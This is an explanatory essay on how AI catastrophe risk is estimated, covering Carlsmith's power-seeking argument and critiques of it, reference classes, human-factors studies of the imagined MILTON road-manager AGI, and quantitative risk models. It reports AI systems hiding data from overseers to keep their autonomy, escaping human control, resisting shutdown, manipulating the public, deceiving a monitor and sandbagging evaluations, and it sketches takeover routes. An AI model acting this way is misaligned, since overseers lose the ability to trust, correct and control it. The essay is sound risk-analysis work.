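Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known argument-based calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. His worry rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent can usually get more of whatever it wants with money, computing power and freedom from interference. A capable planner with the wrong goals therefore has a reason to seek power over people. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

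The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans and have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people. He estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

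| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
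| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is a forecast of AI progress that Carlsmith doesn't defend in the report. He gave the second premise a 20% chance of being false because collections of specialised systems that don't plan might do most of the work people want from AI. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. It seemed very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but developers need only one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, though he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for.

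His doubts about the fourth and fifth premises concern how people would react. He expected many smaller failures first, which companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond to. Even a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the end of human power. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear energy after high-profile accidents, and a frightening AI failure might similarly lead to bans. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest. He admits he had thought little about the sixth premise.

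In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The original figure matches the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but it covers only one route to catastrophe and only the period up to 2070.

### How far the answer moves

Small differences build up quickly in a product. Adding 15 percentage points to each of the first five premises, and leaving the sixth alone, gives

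0.80 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 17.5%

Subtracting 15 points from each gives

0.50 × 0.65 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 1.0%

The results differ by a factor of about 18, and it would be hard to show that 25% is a worse guess than 55% for a premise like the fifth. The total is most sensitive to changes in the lowest probabilities. Lowering the fifth premise by ten percentage points reduces the total by a quarter, while lowering the second by the same amount reduces it by an eighth.

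When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The 2022 revision need not reflect a large change in his views. For example, premises of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10.4%.

Reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith by far more than 15 points. A dozen of them gave totals ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, assigning 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) gave the highest, using a three-premise version of the argument: that APS systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and that the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave these premises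 85%, 95% and 95%, while Carlsmith gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this whole style of reasoning is misleading, and he named it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had cleared four of them. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

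Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. They forget there may be other ways to reach the outcome. And they are reluctant to give steps high probabilities like 95%, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look improbable.

An invented example shows how costly the first mistake can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a catastrophe takes five failures. If control is hard, each failure has a probability of 90%, and if it is easy, 10%. Before anything happens, each failure has a probability of 50%, and someone who multiplies those figures gets

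0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

But the first failure is strong evidence that control is hard. Given the earlier failures, the correct probabilities are about 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, and their product is about 30%. The careless forecaster's estimate is too low by a factor of almost ten, even though each number in it looks reasonable.

The second mistake is easier to see in Carlsmith's own argument. A catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident, or built one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out misuse altogether.

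Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky cited Kaufman's estimate of whether freezing the dead could work as an egregious case. Kaufman had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine oneself in a world where several surprising things have already happened, but he thought this was a reason to be careful, not to give up. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by working through each stage of a sale, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader reported that a former participant in a forecasting tournament recalled the top forecasters using the technique all the time.

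Multiplying the probabilities is correct if they are properly conditional. Silver's article is only weak evidence against doing so, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. However, a project with superforecasters gives some indication that people don't quite manage the conditioning in practice. In May 2023, the superforecasters' median probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their overall probability that all six were true was 1%, five times as high. Some of the gap may not be a mistake, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

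Splitting the estimate into premises is useful because it shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree, which comparing their overall estimates of 1% and 5% would not. The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42% and Carlsmith's to 21%, so they were more worried than he was that developers would be tempted to build dangerous systems. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after deployment, including whether people would contain the damage and whether losing power would be a catastrophe.

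### When a good story pushes the number up

The opposite worry is that people often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, although every added detail can only make it less probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A forecaster who reads a gripping account of an AI takeover and then writes down 30% may not have noticed how many separate things had to go wrong. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide these separate conditions. He also had a nagging sense that his picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that pictures of this type are generally wrong. He adds that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for worrying about the subject.

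Listing many routes to disaster can inflate an estimate just as listing many steps can shrink it, as *Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple-Stage Fallacy* argues. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the probability that at least one leads to disaster is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If the true chance for each route is 0.5%, the combined chance is about 5%. Few readers would object to an estimate of 5% for any single route or be able to tell it from 0.5%.

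Those who favour the higher numbers reply that the extra routes to catastrophe are real. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all be met for a catastrophe, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough. In Soares's model, survival requires many things to go right. Suppose it requires that developers find a way to make AI safe, that every leading company uses it, and that nobody uses a safe system for terrible ends. If each has a 70% chance, given the ones before, the probability that humanity survives is only 34%.

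Both layouts are legitimate, and a consistent forecaster would get the same answer from either, so working the problem both ways is a useful check. Carlsmith restated his premises as reasons to expect survival and estimated about a 95% chance of it, but he admits the exercise was of limited value because he was already used to his original numbers.

### Starting from comparable events

The second method uses a reference class, a set of past events similar to the arrival of AGI, and takes the frequency of disaster in that set as a starting estimate, or prior. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff assembled several such classes for AI that surpasses humans. The table gives the figures for extinction within fifty years.

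| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly intelligent or invasive one | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Extrapolation from AI incidents so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other known threats of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

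Across the classes, his prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean is about 0.03%, so the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of more than 100.

Even within one reference class, the estimate depends on which species the analyst counts as intelligent. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the prior is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so counting all eight lowers the prior to 6.25%. Counting all of the roughly 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11%.

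A sceptic might prefer to count past predictions of doom. Freitas-Groff has no reference class for exactly that, but two of his classes come close. One covers other threats that people have credibly said could end humanity, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and it yields by far the lowest priors. He thinks these are probably too low for AGI, because something pursuing a goal could kill everyone more easily than an accident could. He also allows that they could be too high, since the evidence for the other threats is better.

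The other class covers inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared. None of them has wiped out humanity, and a frequency of zero can't be the whole answer, so he starts from a standard statistical prior that leaves every probability open. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

1 / (2 + 2n)

Counting some 80 inventions separately gives 0.6%, and grouping them into what must be about nine broad categories gives 5%. His highest figure, 6.3%, uses the share of today's emerging technologies that could plausibly cause extinction to guess how many past inventions posed a threat. The record also does little to rule out high risks. If each of nine technologies had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all, and nobody would be alive to record a different outcome.

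He considers the remaining classes even weaker. He extrapolated to the death of eight billion people from a database with at most a few dozen fatal AI incidents, and none of the statistical curves he tried passed a test of fit. For product defects, the highest figure is the share of car models recalled within 50 years, and the lowest is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from recalled meat.

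He also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans AGI would come to control, based on comparisons with the land humans have taken from other species and the assets held by governments and companies. These priors range from 5% to 60%, far above those for extinction. AI could run much of the economy to everybody's benefit, so they are not probabilities of catastrophe. He thinks the prior for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should fall between the two ranges.

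Critics call this kind of exercise reference-class tennis because each side can choose the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what an extreme estimate depends on. For example, a forecaster has to rely on the megafauna class to get an extinction prior in the middle or high double digits. This defence is fair, but his averages still depend on how he weights the classes, and he gives the species class the most weight.

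He recommends treating the result as a starting point, but the choice of reference class still affects the estimate after later adjustments. Suppose a forecaster finds evidence that is five times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one. Multiplying the odds by five raises a prior of 4% to about 17%, but a prior of 0.03% to only 0.15%.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: predicting the outcome without the odds

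*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, claims that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die, whichever company builds it and however events unfold. They compare this prediction to one about a chess game against a grandmaster, where the opponent can't foresee the moves but can foresee who will lose. They regard the prediction as "an easy call", and think it is much harder to predict when or whether superintelligence will be built.

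The argument starts from how developers make AI. They train a system until its behaviour looks right instead of writing goals into it, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. The main comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with a strange goal would have uses for the resources people live on and reason to stop them from interfering, even if it didn't hate them.

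The last step is that the AI would win. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares argued that an AI mainly needs intelligence to gain a decisive advantage. In his view, an AI with an internet connection could earn money and hire people to do its laboratory work, and if it understood proteins well enough, it could design microscopic machines that kill everyone at once.

Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both authors work, insists that the book's thesis is a claim about the world, not a claim that readers should be more than 90% confident. He thinks a non-expert would be wrong to become as pessimistic as its authors after reading only this short book. Still, anyone who acts on the thesis has to decide how likely it is to be true. Soares's figures imply a probability of catastrophe of about 90% once APS systems are feasible, and he would have been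 more optimistic if they arrived after 2070.

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and reached a very different number, which Harms reports in his reply. The review gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents. It then gives a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI is able to defeat humanity:

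0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The reviewer called even this figure insane as a risk to run, and put another 8% on misuse.

Harms sees all three parts of the multiple-stage fallacy here. The reviewer answers that each probability already assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, and that an argument with several controversial steps deserves some scepticism. He points out that if all five steps had a 90% chance, the total would be only 59%. Both arguments have merit, but the second and third failures seem likely to share a cause. If ordinary training fails because nobody can tell what goals a system has learned, better methods will face the same obstacle. Raising the chance that better methods fail from 30% to 70%, and the chance that nobody shuts the systems down from 40% to 70%, increases the total from 2.6% to 10.6%.

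Bentham's Bulldog complained that the book uses the evolution analogy in place of an argument and mostly ignores the differences between evolution and AI training, in which developers can reward the behaviour they want. He took the friendliness of existing models as evidence that this works. Harms conceded that the book doesn't explore those differences exhaustively, but replied that several chatbots have behaved badly and that training on human approval can teach a system to say what people want to hear. Bentham's Bulldog then agreed that the models had been not so much friendly as unable to act on their own.

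Carlsmith's main doubt is about how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive. If they develop as aeroplanes did, which at first flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve, people will see partial failures and have time to correct them. Soares thinks such abilities come in jumps, because an AI that is 90% of the way to a working design for a microscopic machine doesn't have a machine that is 90% as powerful. If he is right, there may be no near miss to learn from, and the 60% chance of a timely shutdown in Bentham's Bulldog's calculation is much too high.

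## Tracing how an imagined AGI system could fail

None of the calculations so far describes a particular AI system doing a particular job. Carlsmith's premise about a trillion dollars of damage, for example, does not specify what the systems responsible control, who supervises them or what goes wrong first, all of which anyone who has to prevent the failure needs to know. Human-factors researchers have tried to supply such details by imagining an AGI, describing the people and organisations around it, and working out what would happen if parts of the arrangement failed.

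The invented setting is called an "envisioned world". Designers in business and spaceflight also use envisioned worlds to make decisions about work that nobody does yet. The Sunshine Coast group's *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (2021) borrows Prometheus, a hypothetical AGI from the physicist Max Tegmark, to discuss what the field of human factors could contribute. The group then invented two systems of its own, the road manager and the combat aircraft.

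### A road manager for 2050

The road manager is called MILTON, short for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. McLean and colleagues, who published their full study in a journal in December 2023, imagined that an Australian state government owns MILTON and introduces it around 2050, which matched published predictions of when AGI would arrive. MILTON controls autonomous vehicles, road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance systems, but people still drive ordinary and partly automated cars on the same roads. Its goals are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and a sound transport economy. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

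The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. They discussed which of today's road-management functions an AGI could take over, set its goals, and listed the people, devices and infrastructure it would need. They also drew on an existing model of Australia's road system, so MILTON's world has a lot in common with the present one.

Six of the researchers then spent two days turning the description into three networks, using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) method. The task network groups 37 sub-tasks under five high-level tasks: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. The researchers linked two tasks if they happen together or in sequence, or if one affects or depends on the other. The social network has 33 agents, which include people, organisations and devices, from cyclists and insurers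 to phone apps and MILTON itself. The information network has 41 pieces of information, such as traffic status, crash data and MILTON's "imagination", meaning its simulations of different courses of action.

In the intact task network, the researchers drew 15 of the 20 possible one-way links between five tasks, so trouble in one task would easily spread to others. People monitor only one of the five tasks, the management of the AGI, and that task has the fewest links to the rest.

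### Following a broken link

The risk assessment uses EAST Broken Links, an extension of EAST. For each link, an analyst lists the information that should pass along it, supposes that one piece doesn't arrive, and records the sender, the receiver, the missing information and the consequences.

One of the links should carry crash and injury data from MILTON to the state government. Suppose automated cars start colliding with each other in a way that human drivers never did. MILTON has the data, but the government doesn't receive them, so officials don't notice the new pattern. Road safety policy stays the same, and people keep dying in crashes that a policy change could have prevented. This could happen even if the cars' sensors, MILTON's software and the officials were all working as intended.

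Crash figures might not reach the government because of a faulty connection or because MILTON hides them. McLean and colleagues suggest that the system might hide figures that reflect badly on it, such as rising deaths, to avoid losing functions or autonomy. The same link is broken in both cases, so an analyst can work out what would follow from a deception without first settling whether future AI will be deceptive. The choice of control, however, depends on the cause. A backup connection would deal with the technical fault, but if MILTON were hiding figures, the government would need them from a source that MILTON doesn't control, such as hospitals.

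The method treats loss of control the same way. In one entry, MILTON's plans don't reach its human controllers, so they can't compare the plans with what MILTON is supposed to be doing and may lose control of it. In another, MILTON's objective functions (the formal statement of its goals) don't pass from the task of managing the AGI to the task of operating it, so MILTON may choose its own functions and remove itself from human control to pursue its own goals.

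That outcome is much more debatable than the one for crash data. A road manager that received no objectives might stop, or continue with the old ones. The network doesn't show that the manager would adopt its own goals and resist its operators. The researchers took that possibility from the literature on AGI, including the idea of instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's worry also rests. Someone who doubts that idea will also doubt the entry, and breaking more links in the network won't resolve that doubt.

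### The 363 risks

The analysis identified 363 risks, 141 from broken links between tasks and 222 from broken links between agents. The researchers labelled each risk by what it threatened. Many risks received more than one label, so the totals below add up to 488.

| Label | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
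| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

About 6% of the risks concern MILTON removing itself from human control, and fewer than 1% concern self-preservation. These shares don't measure how serious the dangers are, because a traffic jam and an escape from human control each count as one risk. The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the information. All six efficiency risks that they print as examples start with missing traffic status, so one failure of the traffic sensors could cause all six. If the researchers had listed traffic speed and volume separately, they might have counted twelve.

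The researchers also recorded whether each risk would hold back learning or improvement. In 118 of the 141 risks between tasks, the missing information would make it harder for MILTON itself to learn or improve. Without detailed crash data, for instance, it couldn't learn about new causes of crashes, and its later decisions would suffer. The researchers count all of these as risks, though someone who fears rapid self-improvement might see some of them as safeguards.

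Public relations was a less predictable finding. The researchers say earlier work on AGI risk had not identified this task, yet 73 of the risks they found could damage it, and it connects to all the other tasks. If MILTON gave the public too little feedback on its performance, people might come to distrust the system and have it removed.

In the social network, MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, and would have to influence them through phone apps, the media and social media. More worryingly, the researchers point out that it could use those channels to manipulate people. If it decided that human drivers were the main obstacle to safe roads, it could pursue its safety goal by campaigning against them, lobbying the government, persuading insurers to raise their premiums, or making the roads less usable for them.

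### The uncrewed combat aircraft

For the second imagined system, an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI, Salmon and colleagues combined Broken Links with a method called Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes.

Work Domain Analysis maps a system on five levels, from top to bottom: its purposes, the values by which people judge whether it is achieving them, the functions it must perform, the processes its equipment makes possible, and the equipment itself. Links between the levels show which elements serve which purposes. In the Broken Nodes method, an analyst supposes that one element fails or that the system neglects it, then follows the links to see what else is affected.

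Suppose, as an invented example, that the aircraft's map includes the value "minimise civilian casualties". The analyst breaks it and asks what follows. The aircraft can still find and destroy its targets, perhaps faster than before, but it kills people its commanders wanted to spare, even though all the messages arrived and all the equipment worked. Broken Links could easily miss this failure because it starts from missing information, while Broken Nodes can start from a neglected value.

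The group first analysed the aircraft with Broken Nodes alone. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of the system's other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performs poorly.

The larger study, published in 2024, sorts the risks into five categories:

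- sub-optimal performance, where the aircraft does its job badly
- goal alignment, where it pursues goals in ways that conflict with what people value
- super-intelligence, where it outgrows people's ability to manage it
- over-control, which could mean operators restricting the aircraft too tightly or the aircraft taking too many decisions away from them
- enfeeblement, where people come to depend on the system and lose skills or authority

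Grouping the risks into categories is more useful to an air force than a single list, because the categories need different work. Salmon and colleagues think that existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks. For every other category, they call for new controls across developers, the AGI itself and the wider system. Goal alignment and super-intelligence are new problems for conventional safety management. An ordinary acceptance test can show whether an aircraft hits its target, but it is much harder to test whether the aircraft will act in line with its commanders' other priorities in a situation that nobody anticipated.

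Parts of this imagined world are getting closer to reality. The US Air Force has ordered around 1,000 semi-autonomous combat aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to OECD's *US Air Force Awards Contracts for Semi-Autonomous Combat Aircraft Fleet* (2026). These are still a long way from an AGI that runs the whole system.

### What a component-by-component check misses

Engineers often assess a new design with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which lists the components, the ways each could fail and the effects of each failure. McLean and colleagues object that the method looks at components and failures in isolation. In the case of the missing crash data, a check of MILTON's hardware and software might find nothing wrong, because the failure lies between MILTON and the government.

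An engineer working from a parts list can also include a data connection and trace the effects of its failure through the whole system. But a parts list for a traffic computer is unlikely to include insurers, newspapers or public opinion, whereas an analyst who has to draw a network of everyone involved will probably think of them. For risks like the campaign against human drivers, including them matters more than the exact procedure for breaking links.

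Broken Links covers information that doesn't arrive, but not false information that does, or an accurate command that turns out to be harmful. In the most drastic scenario in the MILTON study, the system learns that roads cause too many deaths and injuries, cost too much and damage the environment, and recommends getting rid of the road transport system. Neither this scenario nor the campaign against human drivers requires a broken link. Both come from the researchers' reasoning about goals and influence, so the systematic part of the study provides little support for its most alarming ideas.

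The researchers also left out cyberattacks and the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, which is a large omission for a system that reaches the public through apps and social media. They broke only the links between MILTON and other agents. Judging from its published scores, MILTON has about 19 outgoing and 12 incoming links, of the 546 in the whole social network. A breakdown between the police and the emergency services, for example, would not appear among the 222 risks. The researchers acknowledge that they have identified only some of the potential risks.

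### How much depends on the analysts

The same team invented MILTON, drew its networks, broke the links and judged the results. One researcher broke the links, a second reviewed the work and the others then suggested revisions. Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. The researchers answer that some of them developed the EAST methods, that the team has long experience of road safety, and that there are no outside experts because no one is building such a system. There may be no outside experts on MILTON as a whole, but police officers, insurers and traffic engineers could have said whether the links to their own work looked realistic.

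Reviewing a colleague's table is also different from repeating the analysis, because a reviewer can easily spot a doubtful entry but may not notice that one is missing. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* describes a test of a related method, Net-HARMS, in which researchers compared participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals performed poorly, but pooling the results within each group improved their validity significantly.

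Simple arithmetic shows why pooling can help. If each analyst finds 40% of the risks, and they work independently, the share that at least one of three analysts finds is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Pooling would help less among colleagues who have worked together for years and tend to think of the same things. It also collects everyone's false alarms.

The choice of method may matter too. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared EAST Broken Links with three other methods on a hypothetical workplace, scoring the results against a benchmark analysis. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how control over a system can become unsafe, did best overall, with the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest score on a measure that combines correct and incorrect answers. However,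 each method had only one analyst, so differences in the analysts' skill may explain the result. In another trial, people used EAST Broken Links, Net-HARMS and System-Theoretic Process Analysis on two occasions, and all three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

The Net-HARMS test and McCormack's comparison checked predictions against other analyses, so they can show that an analyst agrees with experts, but not that the predicted failures happen. To test that, researchers would have to analyse a system before it enters service and compare the failures they predict with later incident reports. They can't do this for MILTON or the combat aircraft, since neither exists, but they could for a less capable traffic system or drone that is about to enter service. Evidence from present-day AI is only indirect. For example, McLean and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4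 pretended to have impaired vision to get a person to help it past an online security check. This shows that a model can deceive someone to complete a task, but not that a system managing road traffic would hide its plans from its controllers.

The group has since moved towards putting such methods into practice. In *A framework of human factors methods*, Salmon and King set out activities and methods for each phase of a defence project that involves AI. They stress starting early, but say that researchers still have to develop methods for considering ethical principles when a military decides what capabilities it needs. At that stage it is still cheap to change the plans or decide not to build the system.

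The MILTON study doesn't assign probabilities to its 363 risks or rank them by severity. Even if the list were complete and accurate, a regulator deciding which risks to deal with first would need estimates of how often each link is likely to break, whether one fault could break several links at once, and how much harm would follow.

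## Quantitative risk models

Analysts turn a list of failures, such as the 363 for MILTON, into a quantitative risk model by connecting each failure to a harm and putting numbers on the connections. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which determines how likely and how severe each path is. Engineers in other industries have long used a few kinds of diagram that combine the two.

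### Trees, bowties and networks

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent controls the chemical dosing at a city's waterworks. About once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, it orders a dose that would injure more than 50 people. A limiter in the pump should reject the order. If it doesn't, a human operator who reviews the agent's orders should stop it. If the operator misses it, a sensor at the outlet should shut a valve. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time.

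An event tree starts from the dangerous order and branches forward, depending on whether each safeguard works:

| After the dangerous order | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter rejects it | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| The limiter fails and the operator stops it | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Both fail and the sensor shuts the valve | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0018 |
| All three fail and people are injured | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0002 |

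The last line amounts to one catastrophe in 5,000 years, which nobody could check by waiting. The first line is easier to check, because if the limiter rejected a dangerous order every few months, the managers would soon know that the figure of 0.2 was much too low.

A fault tree runs the other way. It starts from the injuries and works back to everything that could have produced them. Here the injuries require a dangerous order and the failure of all three safeguards, so those four conditions meet at an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies. Further down, the operator might fail because the alert never arrives (4%) or because they see it and misjudge it (6.25%). Either is enough, so these two meet at an OR gate:

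0.04 + 0.0625 − (0.04 × 0.0625) = 0.10

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both would have happened.

A bowtie diagram joins the two trees, with the dangerous order in the middle. The causes, such as a faulty reading or an intruder's instructions, go on the left, along with the barriers that should prevent the order. The possible consequences go on the right, along with the barriers that should limit them, which here are the three safeguards. Bowties are easy to read, so they suit meetings between engineers and managers.

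In a Bayesian network, each event is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first affects the second. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. An analyst can draw arrows from one cause to several failures, and can enter a new observation anywhere in the network and recalculate the other probabilities, both of which are awkward in a simple tree.

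### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of 0.0002 assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so that the failure of one says nothing about the others. Suppose instead that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have one shared cause, such as a bad software update that disables the limiter, the operator's screen and the sensor together. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time. But all three now fail together 1% of the time, and in the remaining 99% each fails separately with a probability of about 9.1%. The chance that all three fail is

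0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

Multiplying by 0.2 gives about 0.002 catastrophes a year, or one roughly every 500 years. The risk is ten times as high, but testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the difference.

The shared cause also means that the managers would reduce the risk far more by removing it than by adding a fourth safeguard. A fourth safeguard that failed 10% of the time would cut the risk by 90% if failures were independent, but by only about 6% if the same update could disable it too. Early failures are also more alarming when safeguards share a cause of failure. Once the limiter has failed, the chance that the sensor will fail rises from 10% to about 18%, and then to about 59% once the operator has failed too.

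For advanced AI, the most worrying shared cause of failure is the AI itself. An agent that can make a dangerous order look routine might get it past both a human reviewer and a second AI that monitors the first, particularly if the monitor is a copy of the same model. Errors in the risk estimates can also share a cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that analysts who rely on tests of an AI system will underestimate every risk at once if the tests miss some of its abilities. Tests could miss abilities because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such an error to matter more than any other number in the risk model.

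### What happened to WASH-1400

Nuclear regulators had to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened. They had long argued that physical barriers would contain the radiation from even the worst reactor accident. By 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so the safety argument came to depend on meltdowns being very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led a three-year, $3 million study of how likely meltdowns were. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

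The team improved on all earlier fault-tree work but had limited data. According to the NRC's history, the executive summary nevertheless presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid their uncertainty. Some officials had wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review among the study's faults. After a congressman complained, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible". The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

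Two months later, in March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. Wellock (2011), in *The Reactor Safety Study*, notes that WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered risk models important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

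The study had therefore done better at finding the causes of an accident than at showing how safe reactors were. Even this success rests mostly on one accident, which can't show whether a very small probability was correct. Regulators never relied on the numbers alone. *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process* describes the NRC's 1995 policy of using probabilistic analysis to complement fixed engineering requirements. Touzet and colleagues found a similar combination in all five industries they examined, including aviation and finance. They think that AI needs both too, but that developers can't yet offer firm guarantees about systems whose internal workings they don't understand.

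### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and his colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried to do for AI what WASH-1400 did for reactors. Their basic formula is

risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

For deliberate misuse, the frequency is split into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. AI might lead new people to attempt attacks or let existing criminals work faster, and a single frequency figure would not distinguish between these effects.

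As with Carlsmith's premises, small changes in the factors build up. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups make 20 attempts a year each, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is

100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $20 million a year

If AI increases each of the four numbers by 20%, the loss rises to about $41 million. A defender who looked at only one of the numbers might think the change was modest.

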